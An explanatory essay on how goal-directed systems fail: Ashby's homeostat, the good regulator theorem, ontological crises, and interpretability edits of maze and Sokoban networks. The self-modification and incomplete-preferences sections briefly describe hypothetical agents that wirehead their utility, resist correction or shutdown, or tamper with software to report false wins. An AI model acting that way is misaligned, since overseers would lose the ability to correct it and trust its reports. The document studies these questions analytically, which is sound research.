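The homeostat has four similar units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sends an electric current proportional to how far its magnet has swung from the centre, and this current pushes the magnets of the other three units. Each connection has a strength and a direction in which it pushes.

With some settings, the magnets return to the centre whenever somebody pushes one aside, but with others, a small displacement grows until the magnets swing far from it. Ashby therefore gave each unit a rotary switch with 25 positions that set some of these directions and strengths, using values from a table of random numbers. The four switches have 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. While a magnet is more than about 45 degrees from the centre, its unit's switch moves to a new position every two or three seconds, and it stops once the magnet is back within that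 limit.

Ashby called such a system *ultrastable*. *A framework for adaptive behaviour* (Di Paolo, 2006) describes ultrastability as double feedback. One loop runs through the magnets and corrects ordinary disturbances. A second loop runs from the limits to the switches and changes the first loop when that loop fails. The second loop only rejects any wiring that lets a magnet cross its limit, without working out which wiring would be better.

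The magnets' positions stand for an animal's *essential variables*, such as body temperature and blood sugar, which must stay within limits for it to survive. Much else about the animal can change. In *Unity, Plasticity, Catastrophe*, Bates (2014) recounts Ashby's example that a mouse trying to evade a cat can survive losing an ear but not ending up in four pieces.

Di Paolo sees a gap in this idea, because an animal should die when a truly essential variable goes out of bounds, which leaves no time to adapt. The 1952 book partly avoids the problem by placing the limits that trigger a change closer to normal than the limits that kill. The trigger limits must then be in the right places, and Ashby credited natural selection with putting them there.

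### Reversing a connection

In one experiment, Ashby connected three units in a ring, so that magnet 1 moved magnet 2, magnet 2 moved magnet 3, and magnet 3 moved magnet 1. A random switch controlled the first connection, Ashby controlled the second by hand, and the third always pushed magnet 1 the opposite way to magnet 3. He then reversed the second connection.

| Stage | 1 moves 2 | 2 moves 3 | 3 moves 1 | Result of pushing magnet 1 down |
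|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reversal | Same way | Same way | Opposite way | The ring pushes it back up |
| Just after the reversal | Same way | Opposite way | Opposite way | The ring pushes it further down |
| After the search | Opposite way | Opposite way | Opposite way | The ring pushes it back up |

A ring like this corrects a disturbance only if an odd number of its connections push the opposite way. Ashby's reversal made the number even, so the magnets swung away from the centre and the switch began to move. The switch stopped at a setting that reversed the first connection, which made the number odd again and compensated for Ashby's reversal without undoing it.

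In another test, Ashby joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. This made the system unstable, and the switches moved until it was stable again. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable once more, because the new wiring worked only with the fibre in place. A system that has adapted to damage may therefore fail when somebody repairs the damage.

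Ashby compared these results with operations on monkeys. Marina had swapped the attachments of two muscles that turn a monkey's eyeball inwards and outwards. After the wound healed, the monkey's eyes still moved together. Sperry had crossed the nerves to the muscles that bend and straighten a spider monkey's arm. The monkey's movements were badly uncoordinated at first, but improved until it moved about almost normally. Ashby argued that, for the cerebral cortex, a crossed muscle is much like a lever that has to be pushed instead of pulled, so the same process could adapt to either.

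His explanation assumes that double vision or clumsy movement disturbs the brain enough to trigger changes in it. It also doesn't fully fit Sperry's monkey, which improved gradually, whereas a homeostat fails completely on each trial until one succeeds completely. Ashby acknowledged that living things differ from the homeostat in this way. The operations are good evidence that animals can compensate for a reversed connection, but weak evidence that they do it by random search.

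Di Paolo later tried a similar reversal on robots that steered towards a light. The connections between a robot's artificial neurons changed only when a neuron's activity was too high or too low. He had used simulated evolution, with normal sensors only, to produce robots that approached the light and kept their neurons' activity within these limits. When he swapped a robot's left and right sensors, its neurons' activity went outside the limits, its connections began to change, and it eventually approached the light again. The limits applied only to the neurons' activity, so the robot probably recovered its original goal because evolution had linked stable activity to approaching the light.

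### Limits that have to stay fixed

The homeostat can recover because its limits stay the same while its wiring changes. However Ashby changed the connections, the search could end only at a wiring that kept the magnets near the centre. If the limits move, or the sensor that reports on them changes, the search ends at a different wiring.

In Ashby's numerical example, an ultrastable system keeps a reading between 0 and 10, and the reading is 5*a* − 20, where *a* is some quantity in the world. The system can settle only when *a* is between 4 and 6. If the sensor changes so that the reading is 5*a* + 5, the system can settle only when *a* is between −1 and 1. It now keeps *a* around 0 instead of 5, but it searches and resists disturbances as well as before, so someone who did not know the original goal would see nothing wrong.

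Ashby also imagined a mobile homeostat that sought bright places. With a red or green filter over its light sensor, it would seek places of that color. Battle's *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* reports simulations in which the homeostat's design successfully controls a mobile robot that must stay within range of a light.

A sensor that stops signaling is more dangerous, because then nothing triggers a search. Ashby describes a seven-year-old girl, reported by Boyd and Nie, who seemed healthy except that she could not feel pain. When she was one, her parents noticed that her arm was crooked, and an X-ray showed a recent fracture and dislocation that she had not complained about. She crawled over rocks at the seaside until her hands and knees had lost their skin. Several times her mother smelled burning flesh and found her leaning against a hot stove.

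Critics argue that a machine has no goal of its own if its builder chose its limits. According to Bates, the French philosopher Georges Canguilhem held that a machine always gets its purpose from outside, while an organism is organised around its own survival. The commentary *Ashby's Passive Contingent Machines Are not Alive* also contrasts Ashby's machines with living beings, which it describes as actively goal-directed. Another commentary, *Standing on the Broad Shoulders of Ashby* (2013), replies that critics should distinguish the purposeless mechanism from the purposeful organism it models.

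If goal-directedness means selecting behaviour for its outcome, it does not matter who chose the limits. How a system breaks down depends more on where the limits are located. An animal's limits depend on the same kind of tissue as the rest of its nervous system, so an injury can alter both.

### How the search fails

Even with sound limits and sensors, an ultrastable system can fail when danger comes without warning. Ashby imagined a homeostat with a powerful spring that would drag the magnets away if they entered one particular state. The machine would not avoid that state, since no limit is crossed until the spring has gone off. The search for a stable wiring can also fail if the switches move too quickly, replacing a good wiring before the magnets have had time to return, or too slowly, giving a bad wiring time to do serious damage.

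Stable wirings may also be too rare to find. In a model where each variable's rate of change is a weighted sum of all the variables, a system with random weights is stable half the time if it has one variable and a quarter of the time if it has two. Ashby tested larger systems with random numbers, and his results suggested that the chance of stability becomes small as variables are added. According to Bates, the biologist C. H. Waddington disagreed that more variables make instability more likely, and argued that complexity gives an organism more possible states in which to find order. Both could be partly right, because a larger system may have more stable wirings in total, but a random search takes longer if they make up a smaller share of all wirings.

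A system made of stable parts can be unstable. Ashby gives a three-variable example in which each variable is stable alone and so is every pair, but all three together are unstable. In another example the whole is stable, but holding one variable constant makes the other two unstable. Similarly, a brain lesion that silences one area could cause a symptom by destabilising healthy areas which that area had kept stable. It would then be hard to infer from the symptom what the lost area did.

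The search can also take too long. Ashby compared three arrangements of 1,000 units, where each unit had a probability of one half of becoming stable in any given second.

| Arrangement | Approximate average time | With *N* = 1,000 and *p* = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| All units must become stable in the same second | 1/*p*ᴺ seconds | 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| Units become stable one after another, and each stays stable | *N*/*p* seconds | 33 minutes |
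| Units search separately at the same time | On the order of 1/*p* seconds | A few seconds |

(Ashby printed 8 minutes for the second arrangement, but his formula gives 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes.) A brain that worked like an enlarged homeostat, with every part affecting every other, would in practice never adapt.

Ashby's remedy was to join the parts loosely, so that one part can keep a successful setting while others are still searching. He cites an experiment on sea anemones, which at first swallow filter paper soaked in meat juice. If an experimenter alternates paper and meat on one side of the mouth, that side starts to reject the paper after about eight or ten trials, but the other side still accepts it and has to learn separately.

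Completely separate parts could not coordinate a complex animal. Ashby proposed that parts become independent for a time and then interact again. Two parts that affect each other only through some intermediate variables are independent as long as those variables stay constant. A learner driver may steer towards the pavement when trying to change gear, while a practised driver can change gear without disturbing the steering. But loosely joined parts that settle separately could settle on incompatible targets, like two climate-control units set to different temperatures.

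### Whether a good regulator must be a model

The homeostat contains no description of its surroundings, yet its final wiring suits them. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, offered a proof that this kind of match is necessary. In their set-up, the state of a system and the action of a regulator together determine an outcome. They measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is lower when the outcomes vary less:

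*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*)

For example, suppose a third of days are cold, a third are mild and a third are hot. A regulator heats a room on cold days, does nothing on mild days and cools the room on hot days, so the room is always at 20 degrees. Only one outcome occurs, so the entropy is 0.

According to the theorem, the simplest of the best possible regulators always takes the same action when the system is in a given state.

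1. Suppose a regulator sometimes heats fully on cold days, which brings the room to 20 degrees, and sometimes heats gently, which brings it to 18. Shifting some probability from one action to the other, in whichever direction makes the probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal, lowers the entropy. So the regulator was not one of the best.
2. One of the best regulators may still alternate between two actions on cold days if both lead to the same outcome. Dropping one of them changes no outcome and leaves a single action for each state.

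A "model" in this sense is only a rule for what to do in each state. John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, called the paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, he says the proof shows that an optimal regulator without unnecessary noise is equivalent to one that first works out the values of the system's variables. The regulator need not contain anything about how the system works, and it can ignore the system if the same action is best in every state.

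Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, though they called these unnecessarily complex. They also measured success by how consistent the outcome is, regardless of which outcome occurs, so a regulator that always held the room at 45 degrees would score perfectly.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a different theorem that covers every good regulator. They start with a set of acceptable combined states of agent and environment. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting points, the combined state stays acceptable forever. An observer can then treat each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that can occur with it on paths from those starting points. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently with what the agent senses and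 does.

This generality means that some models are trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" never changes, unlike the beliefs of a detective, which change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject the conclusion that an engineer has to start by building a model, and stress that the beliefs depend partly on the observer who attributes them.

### A regulator with a damaged model

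In the room example, the regulator's model is damaged when an entry in its rule is wrong. If the regulator starts to treat hot days as mild, the room might be at 20 degrees on two-thirds of days and 28 on the rest, which raises the entropy of its temperature from 0 to 0.92 bits. Testing the regulator only in winter would not reveal the fault, because the error affects only hot days.

A regulator can keep working after its model is damaged. Conant and Ashby describe a cow standing in a stream of icy air. Its skin senses the cold and its nervous system responds, so its blood temperature rises before it has fallen. A second mechanism in the brain generates heat only after the blood has cooled, and normally serves as a reserve. A cow that lost the first mechanism could still correct its temperature, but later and less exactly. Similarly, patients with cerebellar damage still reach their targets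 after losing some ability to predict.

A model can also become wrong without damage when the world changes. Conant and Ashby note that the best rule changes when the system's behaviour does, but their theorem does not show how a regulator could find the new rule. The homeostat's second loop is one way to find it. When Ashby reversed a connection in the ring, the old switch setting became wrong for the new circuit, and the search replaced it.

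Without such a loop, a regulator can keep acting as if it were in a different environment. Virgo and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing the environment an agent is in from the one an observer interprets it as believing it is in. Its actions may suit the believed environment but fail in the actual one. But observers can disagree about the agent's goal. If a regulator leaves the cooling off on hot days, one observer might say that it mistakes hot days for mild ones, and another that its goal is a warm room in summer.

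## Ideal optimizers whose world model, utility function or unity is changed

An agent's goal can refer to things in its model of the world. If the agent adopts a new model without those things, it may no longer have a definite goal, whereas a regulator with a wrong model of the weather still has a definite temperature to aim for. Researchers have worked out how this change and two others would affect an ideal agent, which always picks the action with the highest expected utility. Nobody has built such an agent, but it is useful to study because its model and utility function are separate by definition, so a theorist can change one and hold the other fixed.

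### A goal that refers to things the new model lacks

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent with a classical model of physics that tries to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis* because the agent cannot plan until it has translated its goal into the terms of its new model, or ontology. Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the designers want changes in the world, and such an agent might tamper with its inputs instead.

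De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action *x*, a table *T*ˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to another. Another table, *A*, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The method searches for a map φ from new states to old ones and a map ψ from old states to new ones. Either map can match one state to several, with a probability for each.

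Good maps let each model stand in for the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, the agent can translate its state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. The answer should match what the new model predicts directly, and the sensor readings should match too. The method therefore minimises the following cost, where subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one:

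Σₓ D(*T*₁ˣ ‖ ψ*T*₀ˣφ) + D(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ D(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣψ) + D(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁ψ)

D measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero if they agree, and infinite if the translation rules out something that can happen. (The paper's formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which does not fit de Blanc's description of the method, so this version follows the description.) The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to.

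Suppose a robot believes it is in a corridor with three places, left, middle and right, that look different. It can step left or right, and it stays put if it steps into an end wall. It values left at 0, middle at 4 and right at 10. It then learns that the middle is two parallel passages that look alike. Stepping in from either end leads to each passage half the time. From either passage, a step left leads to the left place and a step right leads to the right place.

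| New state | Old state it maps to | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0 |
| North passage | Middle | 4 |
| South passage | Middle | 4 |
| Right | Right | 10 |

In the other direction, the old middle maps to each passage with probability ½. For a step right from the left end, the new model predicts the north or south passage with equal probability. The old model predicts the middle, which translates back into the same two passages with the same probabilities. All the other comparisons also agree, so the mismatch is zero and no other maps can do better.

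Even with a perfect score, the new utilities are partly arbitrary. The passages have the same utility because they behave alike, but the old goal doesn't specify whether the 4 was for both of them or only one. *Ontology identification*, a tutorial on the problem, describes an agent that wants to make as much diamond as possible and then discovers that atoms have nuclei. It has to decide whether carbon-14, which bonds like carbon-12 but has two more neutrons, counts as carbon. The tutorial compares this to people deciding whether to care about a chimpanzee as they would about a person.

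The method also ignores the names of states, because de Blanc wanted the maps to depend only on structure. Suppose the old model already included both passages, and the robot valued only the north one. If the new model has the same structure, the method can match north with north or north with south. Both matches fit perfectly, but the second would make the robot seek the wrong passage.

Other cases have no perfect map. If the four new places stood in a row, mapping both middle places to the old middle would give an infinite error, because it would rule out a step from one middle place to the other. To avoid this, the method would have to spread the maps' probabilities over more places. De Blanc tested a corridor that turns out to have five places instead of four, using a program that started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The program found several different solutions.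 In the best of ten runs, the right end mapped to the right end, so an agent that wanted to stand there would still want to. But the new central place mapped to each of the two old middle places with a probability of about one half. If the agent had valued one of those at 10 and the other at 0, it would value the new place at about 5.

If the translation works, an observer sees no change in the agent's behaviour. If the agent matches the passages wrongly, the observer sees it competently pursue a different target. An agent that makes no translation behaves most strangely. The tutorial considers a diamond maker that finds no basic carbon atoms in its new model and gives every world without them a utility of 0. It would ignore the worlds it now thinks likely and act on the tiny chance that carbon atoms are basic after all, perhaps because a giant computer made of atoms is simulating quantum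 physics. It would plan as well as before, but an observer would struggle to see the purpose of its actions.

All this depends on idealising a goal as an exact function over a list of states. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and too demanding for large models. The thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016) argues that the ontology identification problem is many problems of differing difficulty. One group involves changes in how finely a model divides the world, as when one place turns out to be two.

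Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two models that make the same predictions about a pair of observations and whose concepts fully explain how the observations are related. A concept in one model is guaranteed to translate into the other, as a function of the other's concepts, only if you can work out its value from either observation alone. Their example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two distant chunks of the gas have the same temperature, and once you know it, the details of one chunk reveal nothing more about the other.

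De Blanc's temperature-keeping agent may therefore fare better than he supposed. But agents usually change models because the old one predicted badly, so the two models may differ on the observations that matter. And for some sets of observations, no concept meets the conditions.

### An agent that can rewrite its own goal

An agent that can edit its own code could deliberately replace its goal. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that most advanced AI systems would avoid doing so. The agent would judge the change by its current utility function, which would give it a low score because the agent would then work towards something else. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro gives the example of a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books and then destroys what it used to value.

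Omohundro allows three exceptions.

- The utility function may refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for storing a different function.
- The function may take up so much storage that deleting parts the agent never expects to use is worthwhile.
- The agent may gain by adding a desire for costly revenge and showing it to rivals, who then leave it alone.

Hibbard proved a version of the main claim in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues removed that restriction, compared three kinds of agent, and showed that the result depends on how the agent calculates the value of its future.

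A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have then. An *ignorant* agent uses its current function, but predicts the future as if its current policy would still choose its actions. A *realistic* agent also uses its current function, but predicts what its modified self would do.

Their example is a chess program that discovers a bug through which it can set its utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose it expects to win nine of its next ten games without using the bug, and that each win is worth 1. If it uses the bug, it will have no reason to choose good moves and will lose all ten.

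| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of using the bug | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 9 | 10 | Uses the bug |
| Ignorant | 9 | 9 | Either |
| Realistic | 9 | 0 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent counts ten perfect scores from its future self. The ignorant agent expects to go on winning either way, so it may wreck its own play by accident. Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent's goal is safe from its own modifications under these conditions:

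1. The agent's initial policy is optimal, judged by its original utility function and by correct predictions of what its modified selves would do.
2. It knows how each available modification would change it.
3. Its utility function and its expectations about the world depend on its other actions and on what it observes, but not on the modifications themselves.

Every policy the agent then adopts will choose optimal actions, as judged by the original utility function, in every situation the agent reaches. The agent may still rewrite its code, perhaps to run faster, and the new code might behave badly in situations that never arise.

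The third condition explains two of Omohundro's exceptions. A utility function that refers to itself depends directly on the modification. A desire for revenge works only because rivals see the modification and respond to it, so the agent's observations also depend on the modification. In the model, storage is free, which excludes the remaining exception.

The hedonistic agent would suddenly start playing chess badly. It might then fight anyone who tried to restore its old goal, or it might not care if they switched it off. Everitt and colleagues leave open which would happen. The realistic agent would keep playing well, but it would resist correction if its designers had given it the wrong goal. It might also remove parts of itself that researchers wanted to keep. For example, exploration usually lowers expected utility, so the agent may modify itself to stop exploring and then get stuck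 with a wrong model of the world.

The proof does not cover damage from outside, such as a stroke or an engineer's edit. It also does not rule out the chess program tampering with the board software so that it reports wins that never happened. Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, since they maximise that function. The proof relies most on the idealisation when the agent predicts what its modified self would do. An agent that predicts this badly could lose its goal while trying to protect it.

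### A committee whose members can each veto

Omohundro also argued that self-improving systems would come to maximise expected utility, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive around the three cities for ever. Preferences can also fail to fit a utility function because they are *incomplete*, meaning that for some pair of options the agent neither prefers one nor is exactly indifferent.

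In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth showed that an agent with consistent but incomplete preferences over a finite set of options behaves like a committee whose members each have a utility function and can veto any change. The follow-up *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by Wentworth and David Lorell, gives an example in which two people share a pizza.

| Topping | Utility for David | Utility for John |
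|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

If John and David have a mushroom pizza, they will swap it for pepperoni, which both prefer. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. No single utility function fits these choices, because treating the pair's lack of preference as a tie would make anchovy equal to both mushroom and pepperoni. Those two would then be equal to each other, though both people prefer pepperoni.

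An observer would see an agent that tends to keep what it has, so its final state depends on its starting state. Two members with vetoes leave things as they are, unlike two climate-control units with different settings, which push against each other. Wentworth was originally interested in financial markets, which he argued have no utility function because their choices depend on how wealth has come to be distributed among the traders.

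### Whether such an agent can be exploited

A *money pump* is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards, even though it knew in advance what trades were coming. Suppose an agent with the couple's preferences has pepperoni. It has no preference between pepperoni and anchovy, or between anchovy and mushroom, so it might swap pepperoni for anchovy and then anchovy for mushroom. It would end up with mushroom when it could have kept pepperoni, which it prefers. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson uses a pump of this form to argue that rational preferences must be complete.

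The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that the agent can escape the pump by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up pepperoni, it would refuse mushroom and keep anchovy. Thornley shows that this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can reason backwards from them. The agent must also remember what it turned down, so losing that memory could make it exploitable even if its preferences stayed the same. Wentworth's committee is safe from this pump because John would veto the first swap.

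Thornley also disputes a broader claim, common in writing on AI safety, that "coherence theorems" prove an agent must maximise expected utility or else follow a *dominated* strategy. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The best-known theorem, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, proves that preferences fit expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions, including completeness, and does not mention dominated strategies. Money-pump arguments do involve dominated strategies, but they need further assumptions, and Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions assume completeness. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) agrees that rational agents need not have complete preferences. It adds that maximising expected utility exactly is too hard to compute, so an agent with limited resources may do better not to try.

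### Whether the committee becomes one agent

Wentworth later changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that the members can do better by signing a contract. Suppose that half the time the couple have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. They can follow four plans.

| Plan | Result | Average utility for David | Average utility for John |
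|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | Half mushroom, half anchovy | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept both | Half anchovy, half pepperoni | 2.5 | 2 |
| Accept only anchovy | Always anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Accept only pepperoni | Half mushroom, half pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |

With their vetoes, they refuse both offers. If they contract to give up one veto each, they accept both offers and are both better off. The contract needs adjusting if one offer is more common. For example, if the pepperoni offer came three-quarters of the time, David would lose by always accepting it, but both would still gain if a random draw made him accept it a third of the time. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such a committee has an incentive to turn itself into a single utility maximiser.

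Wentworth and Lorell list several weaknesses in this argument. The members must agree about which offers are likely. They must also look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which Wentworth and Lorell suggest makes sense if a designer or evolution sets the preferences beforehand. The argument also needs a contract that binds both members, which the two halves of a damaged brain may have no way to make.

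Petersen replied in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) with a rule for agents that plan ahead. Among the plans that are acceptable now, the agent picks one that no other such plan previously beat. Petersen proved that an agent using this rule never knowingly accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. Petersen also argues that the agent's preferences need not gradually become complete, because carrying out one acceptable plan does not make the others unacceptable. If the agent meets choices it had not foreseen, it can come to behave as if its preferences were more complete, but some sets of options always stay unranked.

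The pizza table suggests that both sides are partly right. Refusing both offers is worse for both members than accepting both, so an agent that plans ahead should not behave like the original committee. But none of the other three plans is better than another for both members. The agent can choose any of them without ranking anchovy against pepperoni, so it can avoid waste without becoming a utility maximiser. The dispute matters in practice because Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI systems that do not resist shutdown, and this design would fail if the gaps in their preferences closed over time.

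An outside observer would find it hard to tell whether they had closed. Each of the three remaining plans fits some complete ranking of the toppings, so someone who watched the agent follow one would see what looks like an ordinary, unified goal. Petersen's article makes a similar point with a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict which it will reach, but that does not mean it preferred that one.

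Thornley tests for a gap by slightly improving one option. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar.

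## Trained neural networks whose goal or plan is edited

A trained neural network has millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network does well at its task. Unlike an ideal agent, it has no separate utility function for researchers to change. If the network pursues a goal, researchers have to find out how it does so before they can change that goal.

When researchers edit a trained network's goal or plan, three different results can look alike. Suppose a delivery robot normally takes parcels to the library, but the parcels stop arriving after an engineer edits its software.

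- The edit may have removed the goal. The robot heads nowhere in particular, but drives well once somebody gives it an address.
- The edit may have replaced the goal. The robot drives to the station instead, and finds a detour if a road is closed.
- The edit may have made the goal unreachable. The robot still sets off for the library, but keeps hitting the kerb.

Someone who records only whether parcels arrive would count all three as the same failure.

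### Reading and changing a network's activity

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, and the last layer's activations determine the action. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations depend on the current input. An edit to the activations therefore lasts only as long as the researchers keep applying it, much as the monkeys' tremor lasted only while the cerebellum was cold.

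A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a fact from the activations. For each possible answer *k*, it has a list of weights *w*ₖ, which it multiplies by the activations *g* and adds up:

score(*k*) = *w*ₖ · *g*

Suppose a probe uses two activations to predict whether a box will move up or never move. It scores each answer by multiplying the activations by that answer's weights and adding the results, then picks the answer with the highest score. The weights are (2, 0) for "up" and (0, 1) for "never". If the activations are (1, 3), the scores are 2 and 3, so the probe predicts "never". Researchers can also use the weights to edit the network's activations. Adding the "up" weights gives (3, 3), which changes the scores to 6 and 3 and the prediction to "up". If the network uses the same information to act, its behaviour should change too.

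Other edits use activations from a second run. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) explains *activation patching*, in which researchers run a network on two inputs that differ in one respect, then repeat one run with some activations copied from the other. If the output changes, the copied activations carry information that matters for it. Researchers can also subtract one run's activations from the other's to get a *steering vector*, which they add to or subtract from the activations in later runs.

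A probe shows that a network's activations contain information, but not that the network uses it. If editing the activations changes behaviour, they can influence it, but they may not normally determine the network's goal in that way. Similarly, a tap below the knee makes a person's leg kick, but it doesn't explain how people decide to kick a ball. How much an edit reveals depends on the experiment's controls.

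### A maze network that tracks cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a 3.5-million-weight network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

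Mini and colleagues tried to predict which route the network would take in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time, and a formula using three distances was right 82.4%. The network was more likely to choose the cheese when the cheese was close to the corner, a few steps from the fork, or close to the fork in a straight line. They conclude that the network has several goals and that context affects which one it pursues.

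The choice would also be predictable if the agent had a single utility function that valued both places, and valued them less the further away they were. But the agent can't walk through walls, so its choice should then depend on the number of steps to each place, not on straight-line distance. The effect of straight-line distance is weak evidence against a single utility function, because leaving that distance out of the formula lowered accuracy only to 81.7%.

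A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds to the maze. Eleven of these channels had high activity wherever the cheese was. When the researchers set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to 5.5, the network often went to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and putting real cheese in the chosen place worked better still, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese.

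To weaken the pursuit of cheese, the researchers recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork, but adding it had no effect. They also made a corner vector from a maze with an open path further into the top-right corner. Adding it drew the network to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the network away. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

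Subtracting the cheese vector seems to have removed the information that there was cheese in a particular place, and the single-activation edit seems to have added false information of the same kind. If so, the network kept its goal of reaching cheese but had wrong information about where the cheese was. In most of the mazes that the researchers show, subtracting the vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The network could still find its way to the corner, which would also be true if it had lost the goal of reaching cheese. But a network without that goal would ignore cheese anywhere, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

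As a control, the researchers replaced the activity in the 11 channels with activity from other mazes. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, activity from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing. It changed the most likely move at the fork in 11% of 200 mazes, compared with 40% when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else. When they did the same with 11 random channels, the position of the cheese in the other maze made almost no difference. So the cheese channels help guide the network in normal use, but they also carry something besides the cheese's position.

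### A Sokoban network with an editable plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined whether a network planned its moves even though it had learned the game by a model-free method, the kind of learning that many researchers associate with habits.

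The researchers trained probes to read two facts about each square of the board from the network: the direction, if any, from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction, if any, in which the player would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes that received only the board, so the network had already worked out much of the answer. Together, their readings formed routes from boxes to targets. In some examples, walls appeared across an obvious route and the network planned another one, as a goal-directed system should.

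The researchers then built two sets of 200 levels, one for editing the player's route and one for editing a box's route. Each level had a short route, which the network took without an edit, and a long one. The researchers added the "never" weights along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

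| Layer | Player's route, probe's weights | Player's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe's weights | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors may have worked fairly often because each level had only two routes, so disturbing the plan for one could favour the other. The probe's weights still worked much better. In the successful runs the boxes still reached their targets, so the edit had replaced the plan without changing the goal. Edits that were too strong succeeded less often, probably because the activations no longer resembled any that the network normally produces.

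Some edits helped the network. In another 200 levels, the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the player needs to enter. The network failed all of them unless the researchers gave it extra time to compute before moving. Adding the weights for entering the corridor, or for pushing the box out of the way, let it solve levels without the extra time. General disruption would be unlikely to have this effect. In the second layer, however, editing the box's route worked no better than adding a random vector, even though the probe could read the route there.

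Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a similar network had learned to gain extra time by pacing in circles at the start of a level while its plan improved. Someone watching only the moves might think it had lost its goal.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went on to study how this network normally forms its plan. They found 59 channels that store future moves. Erasing what these channels carried over from one step to the next lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing a random 37 of them lowered it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 channels that don't store the plan. It looks as though the goal became harder to reach because the network lost track of its plan.

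The researchers also examined the weights that connect the channels. Some of these weights extend a route forwards from a box or backwards from a target. If the route meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it. This finding is a better response to the objection about edits than another successful edit would be, because it describes what the network does when it isn't edited.

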